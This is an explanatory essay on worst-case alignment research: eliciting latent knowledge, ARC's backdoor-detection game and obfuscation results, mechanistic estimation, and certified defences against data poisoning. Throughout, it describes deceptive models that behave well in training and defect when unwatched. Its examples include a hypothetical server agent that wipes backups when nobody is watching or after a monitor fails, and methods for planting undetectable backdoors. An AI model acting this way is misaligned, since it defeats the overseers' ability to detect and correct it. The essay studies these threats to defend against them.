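In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treated getting a model to report what it knows as a separate problem. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond and whose machinery is controlled by an AI. The AI chooses actions by predicting what the camera will show. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

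If a thief tampers with the camera to make it show a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image, the predictor's computation must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

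Training could produce either of these reporters:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person who saw it would believe.

People are right about every training example, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If they made even one mistake, the human simulator would have the lower loss, because it would copy the mistake. After a perfect theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. An AI that relies on the human simulator will again favour plans that fool people.

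To analyse the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can compute probabilities for the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator computes the human's variable from the predictor's. The human simulator puts only the video and the actions into the human's net and calculates what the human would conclude.

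One proposed fix is to collect better data by having people tamper with the camera themselves and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator uses number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. Training now penalises a reporter that imitates the observer.

However, a reporter could get every training example right by checking for all hundred vulnerabilities, without translating anything. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics unknown to people. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out more generally that many reporters besides the human simulator fit all the training questions. So a fix that excludes the human simulator may still leave the developers with a dishonest reporter.

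### A fix that fails in the Game of Life

Another fix is to add a complexity penalty to the loss. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If that mapping is simpler than the model of human reasoning, the penalty favours the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues test this idea on a learned algorithm that they specify almost completely. It runs in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

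The people in this world can see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, not the individual cells. They explain these counts with a few kinds of object, such as type D, which has size five and moves diagonally. The predictor works without objects. It assigns a probability to every possible history of the cells, discards the histories that contradict the counts so far, and uses the rest to predict the next counts.

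Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at a certain place. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all remaining histories in which D's cell pattern appears there, so it has to store that pattern. The human simulator takes the predicted counts and discards every history of objects that contradicts them. It then adds up the probabilities of the remaining ones that have a D there, so it has to store the human rules about how objects behave.

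As the objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, but rules such as "moves diagonally" grow more slowly. For example, the human rules might take 10,000 bits. If there are five patterns and each fills a box of 100 cells, the dictionary takes about 500 bits, and the penalty favours the direct translator. If each box has a million cells, the dictionary may take five million bits, and the penalty then favours the human simulator, even if the rules have become ten times longer.

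This assumes that the large patterns are irregular, since a repetitive pattern of a million cells has a short description. Irregular patterns are possible, and one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every predictor. The penalty may still select the honest reporter for most networks that developers actually train.

Penalising computing time has a similar problem, because the direct translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the predicted history. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, though, because with a clever enough choice of training questions, simulating human reasoning might take more time than translating.

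### What counts as plausible

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano says he considers a story "basically plausible until proven implausible". Even an improbable story stays plausible as long as some way of filling in the details fits everything he knows. Christiano and colleagues apply the same rule to the Bayes net, requiring a training strategy to work even if the predictor works that way, however unlikely that is.

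If every algorithm Christiano can think of fails, he may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. Each assumption narrows the range of the guarantee, so it belongs in the threat model. One commenter thought alignment researchers are too reluctant to add assumptions, and suggested assuming that a certain disastrous kind of wrong prediction is very rare, which experiments could help check. This would make the problem easier, but it would also change the guarantee from "for every learned algorithm" to something closer to "for most of them", which is an average-case claim.

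Shah liked the method but didn't see how he could apply it himself. He offered a story that seems to work against any algorithm. The developers fail to consider some circumstance, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in that one. When that circumstance arises, the model does something disastrous. The story is consistent with everything anyone knows, since nobody can consider every circumstance. Yet Christiano evidently didn't count it, and Shah couldn't tell why.

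Christiano replied that he often starts with a story like this, then asks what the rule of thumb is and why it would lead the model to kill people in that situation. He may also check whether another algorithm would fit the training data better or be easier for SGD to find. He conceded that this takes discretion. Filling in every detail could mean specifying a billion parameters, so he asks for more detail a limited number of times and then accepts the story as plausible. Shah answered that they didn't disagree, and that he was describing what he could do, not criticising the method.

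Shah's point is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the result, because two careful people could examine the same algorithm and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other had broken a rule.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* removes some of this discretion. To count something as a failure, the critic has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. These conditions clarify what counts as a failure, but they don't determine which learned algorithms are plausible. A fully specified example such as the Game of Life helps more, because other people can check it.

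Another commenter placed Christiano's method on a scale of five standards for when developers are satisfied with an alignment scheme:

1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
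4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they also have a written argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

For the server agent, ordinary paranoia might mean listing every way the agent could delete the backups and blocking each one. A company with a security mindset might put the backups on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. Its argument that the backups are safe would need only a few premises, such as that the agent can't obtain credentials and that the machine deletes nothing without them, and the company could check each one. At PocketOS, the first premise would have been false.

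The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at naive alignment and the better ones at typical-case alignment, and noted that worst-case alignment turns into ordinary paranoia if almost any story counts as plausible, and into typical-case alignment if very few do. Christiano agreed that no sharp line separates worst-case alignment from ordinary paranoia. He was content for the most plausible remaining story to become less plausible over time. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point on the same path, and expected experiments to replace much of the theoretical work by then.

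### Whether the learned algorithms are too unrealistic

Many people doubt the method because real networks won't learn to simulate atoms or make deductions from a list of axioms. Christiano accepts that they will be messier, but expects capable ones to include steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence, and modelling physics. He doubts that an alignment technique that fails for simple reasoning will work for complicated reasoning, and he knows of no technique that works because a model is complicated. People are more likely to be able to understand some part of a larger, messier network, but less likely to be able to understand every part.

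His reply is persuasive when the failure doesn't depend on the simplification. For example, the human simulator fits the training data because people supplied the labels, whether or not the predictor uses a Bayes net. The reply is weaker for the Game of Life example, where the penalty fails only if the honest dictionary is longer than a model of human reasoning. Nobody knows whether it will be longer for the networks developers will train. Christiano and colleagues concede that messiness may change when a method breaks down. They give the caricature of a method that fails once a pure Bayes net has a billion parameters but works for a realistic network with up to a trillion.

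*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, then trained linear probes, simple formulas that read an answer from the network's internal activity. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers, so a very simple translator was usually enough for these models. This is encouraging about typical networks, but it is weak evidence about a predictor whose knowledge goes beyond human concepts, and a translator that usually works does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

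### What a failure story can establish

One good counterexample refutes the claim that a training method is safe for every plausible learned algorithm. The refutation is only as reliable as the story behind it, and Christiano had to repair his story about atoms. A counterexample shows that the method's safety depends on facts about what networks learn, which developers can then try to measure, but it doesn't establish that the method will fail in practice.

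The method can't establish that a proposal is safe. If nobody can think of a failure story, there may be none, or nobody may have looked in the right place. Confidence can still grow as more people look without finding one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one attempt to involve more people, a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, which is modest evidence that its researchers hadn't overlooked an easy solution.

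Before the contest, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report and turned to heuristic explanations, which are meant to account for a network's behaviour but need not be full proofs. For these to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour of a network must have an explanation, a requirement that ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. A single behaviour with no explanation could therefore be an obstacle to the whole approach. But if researchers can define "explanation" formally, they can look for such a behaviour without first agreeing on which stories are plausible.

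## Detecting a hidden trigger: a game with a proved answer

Disputes about which learned algorithms are plausible are hard to settle because nobody has defined "plausible". In their 2024 paper on backdoors, Christiano and colleagues don't rely on the term. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. They treat recognising a trigger as a game between an attacker and a defender, and prove how often the best possible defender wins.

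Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, as Hilton explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024). A deceptively aligned model resembles one with a backdoor whose trigger is any sign that training is over.

### The moves

The functions in the game read a string of n bits and answer 0 or 1. For the server agent, the string could be a log file, and the answer 1 could mean that the agent tries to delete a backup. Both players must use functions from a fixed class F, for example all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. The defender first fixes a detection strategy, which the attacker knows. Then the game goes as follows:

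1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a changed function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with the trigger x\*.
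5. The defender accepts (meaning "this is the original") or rejects.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs as its strategy requires. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Random guessing wins half the time, so the confidence must be above 1/2 to be useful.

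The defender judges whether each input triggers a backdoor and doesn't have to determine whether the model contains one. Finding a backdoor by inspecting the model can be infeasible, because a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find. Judging individual inputs is easier, and it is enough for monitoring, because the company can tolerate a backdoor in its server agent if it can stop the agent whenever an input triggers the backdoor.

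### If the attacker sees the trigger first

The defender's chances depend on the trigger being drawn after the attacker chooses f. Christiano and colleagues show this using a class with one function for each input. The function for input a returns 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Let D be the uniform distribution over n-bit strings.

Suppose the attacker could see x\* before choosing f. The attacker would let f be the function that outputs 1 only at x\*, and let f\* be the function that outputs 1 only at some other random input. These functions disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, one of which is x\*, so f\* is allowed even if ε is tiny. Whether the referee hands over f or f\*, the defender sees a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input. (The paper makes a small correction for the rare case in which the random inputs coincide.) No strategy can do better than guessing,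 because the attacker has removed a backdoor that was already in f, and the defender can't tell which function came first.

In the real game, the attacker must commit to f beforehand. If f returns 1 at a, then unless x\* is a, the only function in the class that differs from f at x\* is the one that returns 1 at x\*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input that came with it. With 20-bit inputs, this strategy fails about once in a million games.

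### VC dimension and the theorem

A larger class gives the attacker more functions to hide among. The relevant measure of size is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, from learning theory. F shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, F contains a function that gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that F shatters. The class in the example has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions answers 1 at two inputs. The class of all functions on n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ.

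Write d for the VC dimension. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε)

where c may vary from class to class, but only between fixed limits. Christiano and colleagues prove that it lies between roughly 1/2 and 15.

Suppose c is 1 and d is 10,000. If the attacker may change the answer on one input in a million, d × ε is 0.01 and the defender can win 99% of games. If the attacker may change it on one input in ten thousand, d × ε is 1 and the defender can do no better than guess, which wins 50%. Under the proved limits on c, the 99% becomes a range from 85% to 99.5%, while the 50% stays the same to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

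Raising ε makes a backdoor harder to detect because ε is only an upper limit on how many inputs the backdoor may affect, so a higher limit gives the attacker more options without removing any.

The attacker's best strategy uses a set of d inputs that F shatters. Let D give probability ε to each of them except one, which gets all the remaining probability. The attacker answers 0 on that common input, picks the answers on the others at random, and later creates f\* by flipping the answer at x\*. Since F shatters the set, the flipped function is also in F, and a random list of answers with one entry flipped is still a random list. So unless the defender receives the common input, it cannot tell whether the function was altered. The defender therefore has to guess in a fraction (d − 1)ε of games and loses half of those.

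### Learning and voting

The defender's strategy is to predict what f would have answered, then check whether the function at hand answers the same. It goes like this:

1. Label a batch of random inputs from D by running the function at hand on them.
2. Use a learning method to predict, from this batch alone, the answer on the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with fresh batches and take a majority vote.
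4. Reject if the majority disagrees with the function's actual answer.

For any class of VC dimension d, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a method that learns from m − 1 examples and mislabels a random new one with probability at most d/m. The learner therefore predicts better with larger batches, but these are also more likely to include an input where f\* differs from f, from which the learner may pick up the backdoor. The proof sets m to about 1/(5ε), so that at most a fifth of the batches contain such an input.

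With d at 10,000 and ε at one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs and each prediction is wrong at most 5% of the time. If at most 5% of votes are wrong on average, half or more of them can be wrong in at most 10% of games, which is the limit for the original function. For the changed function the limit is 20%, because contaminated batches can add wrong votes, so fewer other errors are needed to make a majority. The two limits average 15%, which gives the 85%. An unusually large number of contaminated batches could still change the result, but with 2,000 votes the chance of that is below one in 20,000.

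Another strategy works nearly as well. The defender picks a single random function, favouring those that rarely disagree with the given one, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising in practice because the defender could approximate it by slightly perturbing a network's weights, without retraining.

### A network with billions of weights

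According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with ten billion weights, 99% confidence (again with c at 1) requires the backdoor to affect at most one input in a trillion. The voting strategy would then train 2,000 new networks on 200 billion examples each to judge one log file. If the backdoor may affect one input in a billion, some attacker can ensure that no defender does better than guessing.

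ARC argues that this is more encouraging than it seems. Suppose a network with about ten billion weights trained on about as many examples. If a deceptive model misbehaved on one input in a billion, it would have done so about ten times during training, which would probably have removed the behaviour. Any deception that survives must therefore be rare, and rare backdoors are the kind that a defender can catch under the theorem.

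The argument holds only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the voting strategy is guaranteed to beat guessing only when d × ε is below 1/30. If this network misbehaved on one input in a hundred billion, d × ε would be 0.1, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee detection. Yet the misbehaviour would have a roughly 90% chance of never appearing in ten billion training examples. However, ARC notes that networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, which would help a defence based on learning.

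### A defender with limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is of theoretical interest only. A class is efficiently defendable if, for any confidence the defender wants, some strategy achieves it in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. ("Small enough" means below one over a fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ.)

If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. Under Leslie Valiant's standard definition, a class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation to it. The defender can use such an algorithm in place of the slow one and vote as before.

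The reverse doesn't hold, at least if all programs can consult a shared table of random bits. In a class of 2ⁿ functions that each read a different part of the table, any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find an f\* close to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. But nobody can learn such a function from a reasonable number of examples. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which each function may have one exception written into its description. The attacker then has a legal move, but the defender can read the exception in the description.

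### Programs nobody can read

Reading the description stops helping once the attacker can obfuscate it. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient procedure that rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. This is a weaker guarantee than hiding everything about a program, which is impossible in general. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator if certain well-studied problems are as hard as they appear.

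Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, assuming that obfuscators and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. A circuit is a network of and-, or- and not-gates, and circuits can express essentially whatever neural networks can. In the proof, the attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, the kind of keyed function that counter mode relies on. It must be possible to puncture the function's key at any chosen input. The punctured key still computes the function correctly on every other input, but gives no usable information about the function's value at the chosen one.

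The attacker uses the obfuscated pseudorandom function as f. After seeing x\*, the attacker writes a program that uses the key punctured at x\* to compute f on every other input. At x\*, the program returns a stored bit, which is the opposite of f(x\*). The attacker obfuscates this program to get f\*, which differs from f only at x\*.

The proof that the defender can't tell f from f\* uses a third program, identical to f\* except that its stored bit is correct. This program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. It is also indistinguishable from f\*, because nobody who has only the punctured key can tell whether the stored bit is correct. Any efficient strategy that could distinguish f from f\* would therefore break either the obfuscator or the pseudorandom function. Cryptographers use the same kind of reduction to prove ciphers secure, but here it protects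 the attacker.

A defender with unlimited time would still win almost every game. A circuit that takes a million bits to describe belongs to a class whose VC dimension is at most a million, and ε here is only 2⁻ⁿ, so with 256-bit inputs d × ε is practically zero. The only obstacle is computing time, and the original key would remove it, because anyone who had the key could compute the correct answer at x\* and compare it with the circuit's output.

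### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class than the extreme cases of circuits and random tables, and they suggest a defense that requires no learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Its size is its number of leaves. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and reject the input if the path to the leaf is too long.

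Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, the defender wants 99% confidence, and the attacker may change fewer than one input in ten billion. The defender rejects any input whose path depends on 17 or more different bits. A random input reaches any particular leaf that deep with probability below 1 in 100,000. The tree has only 1,000 leaves, so the defender raises a false alarm on fewer than 1% of random inputs.

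If f and f\* disagree at x\*, they also disagree on every other input that follows the same paths through both trees. These inputs match x\* on every bit the two paths test, and if both paths were short, there would be more of them than the attacker's limit allows. Because x\* is random, its path in f is almost always short. When it is, its path in the backdoored tree f\* must be long.

Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone, though one exists if the learner can choose the inputs, as the defender can. Either way, a learner would need many examples, while this defence takes about as long as running the tree once. They call the defence mechanistic because it uses how the answer was computed and never compares the function's behaviour on different inputs.

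The most obvious extension of the idea, checking each gate in a logical formula for an unusual combination of inputs, fails. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on exactly one input, although each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. Checking one gate at a time would not reveal that input. Simplifying the formula exposes the rare condition, so a defender might have to rewrite formulas before checking them. It is still unknown whether circuits of small depth are efficiently defendable.

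### How far the analogy goes

In the comparison with deceptive alignment, f is a model that always cooperates, f\* is one that cooperates only while it believes it is in training, D is the distribution of training inputs, and x\* is an input on which f\* defects. The comparison treats training as the adversary because there is no human attacker.

The comparison with a deceptive model breaks down at the second move, because the trigger in the game is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model chooses when to act. Suppose the server agent has learned to wipe the backups when it infers from the logs that nobody is watching. That cue is not a random draw from the training inputs, and it may never have appeared among them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which affects their positive results much more than their negative one.

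The voting strategy works because fresh samples are unlikely to include a random trigger, so the new models learn the original behaviour. For the server agent, the defender would train new models to imitate it on ordinary log files. But whatever made the first training run produce a deceptive agent could make every new model deceptive too, and they might all vote to wipe the backups. Choosing a nearby, more "normal" model may not help either. ARC worries that many such methods would favour deception, because planning towards a goal is a general strategy that may count as simpler than a collection of specific good habits.

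The impossibility result for circuits holds despite the flaw, because the attacker wins even when the trigger is random, and an attacker who could choose it would do at least as well. SGD is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated program with a punctured key. But ARC points out that trained networks are already largely unreadable to the people who study them, so a milder, accidental kind of obfuscation is a realistic problem.

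Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the training. In the circuit example, this would be like watching the attacker generate the key. ARC suggests variants of the game that give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, or that let the attacker choose the trigger provided it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The second variant resembles the case of the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. Neither variant has a theorem like the one for VC dimension yet.

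### Estimating without trusting samples

ARC's current research builds on the idea of watching training, but it now aims to estimate how often a model will fail instead of recognising single triggers. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from adversarial training with a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Training is meant to make catastrophic outputs less likely, but if they are rare, sampling is far too slow to measure their probability.

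Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. The second method relies on the conditions being independent. An agent that waits for the monitor to fail before attacking the backups makes two unlikely conditions occur together, and only an analysis of the agent's internals could reveal this beforehand.

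ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour is like examined behaviour. Suppose a function of n bits returned 1 on all hundred inputs tested, while a rough analysis of its structure suggested an average of 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred known cases and estimate 100/2ⁿ, until someone supplied a structural reason to expect 1s elsewhere. This caution is useful against a deceptive model, whose good behaviour in tests is no evidence about its behaviour on other inputs.

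The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such caution need not reduce accuracy. In its main version, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation that the estimator can use. If the estimator gets that explanation and as much time as it takes to run the network N times, its squared error is no larger than that of an average over N random runs.

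An explanation could satisfy this trivially by containing the answer. To prevent that, ARC splits the network's input into two parts and asks for the average over one part, given a random value of the other. A short explanation can't contain the answer for every possible value.

An estimator that only did as well as sampling wouldn't find catastrophes that are too rare to sample. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, but this is a hope and not part of the conjecture.

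Someone also has to find the explanation. In a second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, sees the same random choices, and takes about as long as training. This version covers every training algorithm, but it bounds the error only on average over random seeds. The estimate could be badly wrong for a few seeds, and a developer who wanted a worst-case guarantee would have to show that none of those seeds produces a deceptive model.

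### What ARC has proved

The strongest published result concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are feed-forward networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

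The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the approximate means and covariances of the units' values, without running any input through the network. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from a normal one. If every layer has n units, one run of the network takes about n² steps, so N samples take about N × n² steps. The method achieves a similar error in about N × n steps.

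The proof requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and an accuracy that sampling would need at least about n² runs to reach. In experiments, Wu and colleagues used the more common ReLU activation function, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. Their method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

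However, the theorem bounds only the average error over random weights, so the error can still be large on unusual networks. Trained networks are unusual compared with random ones, and a network with a hidden trigger may be even more so. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on a two-layer network with a trained second layer, where arbitrary weights can make the neglected high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC has since started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

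### From random networks to trained ones

Mike Winer of ARC describes the rest of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself rather than for ARC. Developers would watch training and note each piece of structure as it enters the weights. They would turn these notes into advice for an estimator that already works on random networks. With this advice, the estimator would estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate. Whenever the model learned a fact that could help it do harm, the advice would contain that fact too.

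The advice is meant to turn a worst case into an average one. A trained network is a very unusual draw from the distribution of random weights, but it may be a typical draw from another distribution that accounts for its structure. If the advice describes that distribution, an estimator that works on average over it could also work for this network. Winer thinks developers have to watch training to get this advice, because it might be impossible to find an obfuscated network's structure afterwards.

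Winer acknowledges that much of the plan is missing. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimate has to be corrected to account for structure, and Winer writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Its researchers have spent very little time on real data, or on what a model should be aligned to. They have also mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons. This is the part of the plan closest to detecting a trigger, and Winer says he can't begin to describe how it would work.

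The matching sampling principle at least gives ARC a standard it can fail to meet, because anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling on a given kind of network. The results so far are good evidence that structure can replace samples when the structure is simple and known in advance, but very little evidence that anyone can extract structure from a network trained on human text.

A former ARC researcher thinks real data is where the plan will most likely fail. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights can explain those events. Researchers therefore have to take some regularities as given. But if they also take as given that the server agent spares the backups in every test, a deceptive agent will pass. Requiring them to explain too much is also a problem, because the model may have learned two facts without learning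 what connects them, and searching for the connection could take far more computing power than the training did. Nobody has a rule for distinguishing the regularities that can be taken as given from those that could hide a plan.

Winer's partial answer is that developers can learn about the world from samples, because the world wasn't shaped to mislead them, and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model, which training may have shaped to do so. This works for questions such as how often users ask for help with homework. It helps less once the model's weights encode the world's regularities, mixed with everything else the model has learned.

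The same critic doubts that the no-coincidence principle holds even in mathematics. According to the Hadamard conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple reason why it should be true. This one example doesn't refute the principle, since somebody may still find a reason, but it makes it risky to assume that every behaviour of a huge network has an explanation that a computer can find in about the time it took to train the network.

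Watching training also requires watching it from the start. A company that adapts a two-year-old base model can observe only its own changes. Unless someone kept enough records to repeat the original training, the company is in the same position as the defender who has the obfuscated circuit but never saw the key.

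## Guarantees over training runs

A company that starts from somebody else's base model inherits a training run it didn't choose. The data, the random seed, the order of the examples and the settings determine the run. A guarantee over training runs has to hold for every combination of these in a stated set. Which combinations belong in the set depends on who or what might have chosen them. An attacker may have planted examples in the data, or the people who trained the model may have cheated. Even if everyone was honest and the seed was picked at random, it may be a bad one.

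### An attacker who plants examples

Data poisoning is planting or altering training examples to change how a model behaves. Suppose the company trains a monitor to classify each of the server agent's commands as safe or dangerous, and outside contributors supply some of the labelled examples. One contributor might submit examples that label a particular command that deletes backups as safe.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage by training many models and letting them vote:

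1. A hash function computes a number from the content of each training example, and the number assigns the example to one of k parts.
2. Each part trains one model, which sees no other data.
3. All k models classify a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An added or removed example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. For this to hold, the hash must depend only on the example's content. If the company dealt out examples in order of arrival, one extra example near the start would push all the later ones into different parts.

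Suppose there are 250 monitors, and 180 of them call a command dangerous while 70 call it safe. Each planted example can move at most one vote from "dangerous" to "safe", which cuts the lead of 110 by two. After 54 planted examples the vote is at worst 126 to 124, and the answer is still "dangerous". After 55 it could be a tie. In general, the answer survives

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

additions or removals, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. An altered example counts as one removal and one addition, because its new content may put it in a different part. The 54 therefore covers only 27 altered examples.

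The proof assumes that a single planted example gives the attacker complete control of one model's vote, so it covers poisoning methods that nobody has invented yet. The company doesn't need a clean copy of its data, because the theorem also applies in reverse, from the collected data to the clean data. If the vote on the collected data is 180 to 70, and at most 54 of the examples are planted, then training without them would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

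The method loses accuracy because each model is trained on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. With 50 parts, the average model classified 56% of test images correctly and the vote classified 70% correctly. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay the same if nine training images were added or removed. With 250 parts, each model had about 200 training images, the vote's accuracy fell to 56%, and the guarantee for half of the test images covered only five changes. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. With 1,200 parts, the vote was correct on 96% of them, and the same guarantee covered 448 changes for half of the test images.

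An attacker who can change only labels is easier to resist, because every model can learn from all the images while using only the labels in its own part of the data. The guarantee then held for half of the CIFAR-10 test images with 392 labels changed, and accuracy was 89%. The company might similarly fine-tune 250 monitors from one pretrained model. It would then have to trust the pretrained model, since any poison in it would reach every monitor.

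*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better certificates by including each example in the training sets of several voters. Voting schemes may not have much room left to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the voters learn from as few examples as possible.

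### Bounding every weight

Voting requires the company to change how it trains. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse an ordinary training run and calculate how far poisoning could have moved each weight. They keep an interval for every weight, which at the start contains only its initial value. At each step of SGD they do the following:

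1. Bound the gradient from above and below, over every way of poisoning the current batch and every setting of the weights within the current intervals.
2. Move the upper end of each interval using the lowest possible gradient, and the lower end using the highest.

When training ends, the intervals contain every set of weights that the attacker could have produced. If no network with weights in these intervals approves the backup-deleting command, no permitted poisoning can make the monitor approve it. The attacker may alter up to n examples by a limited amount, or add and remove up to n arbitrary examples. For arbitrary examples, training has to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size, because otherwise a single example could move the weights without limit.

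However, the intervals can widen but never narrow. Suppose the attacker controls one example in each batch of 100, the step size is 0.1, and clipping keeps each example's gradient with respect to a given weight between −1 and 1. The attacker can then place the average gradient anywhere in a range of width 0.02, which widens that weight's interval by 0.002 per step. After 1,000 steps the interval is 2 wide, much larger than the magnitude of most weights in a trained network. This calculation leaves out the honest examples, whose gradients also become uncertain once the weights are uncertain.

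The bounds are looser than necessary in two other ways. The calculation allows for n poisoned examples in every batch, even if the whole data set contains only n. It also picks the n most damaging examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate the method on energy consumption, medical images and autonomous driving. Networks for such tasks are usually orders of magnitude smaller than a language model.

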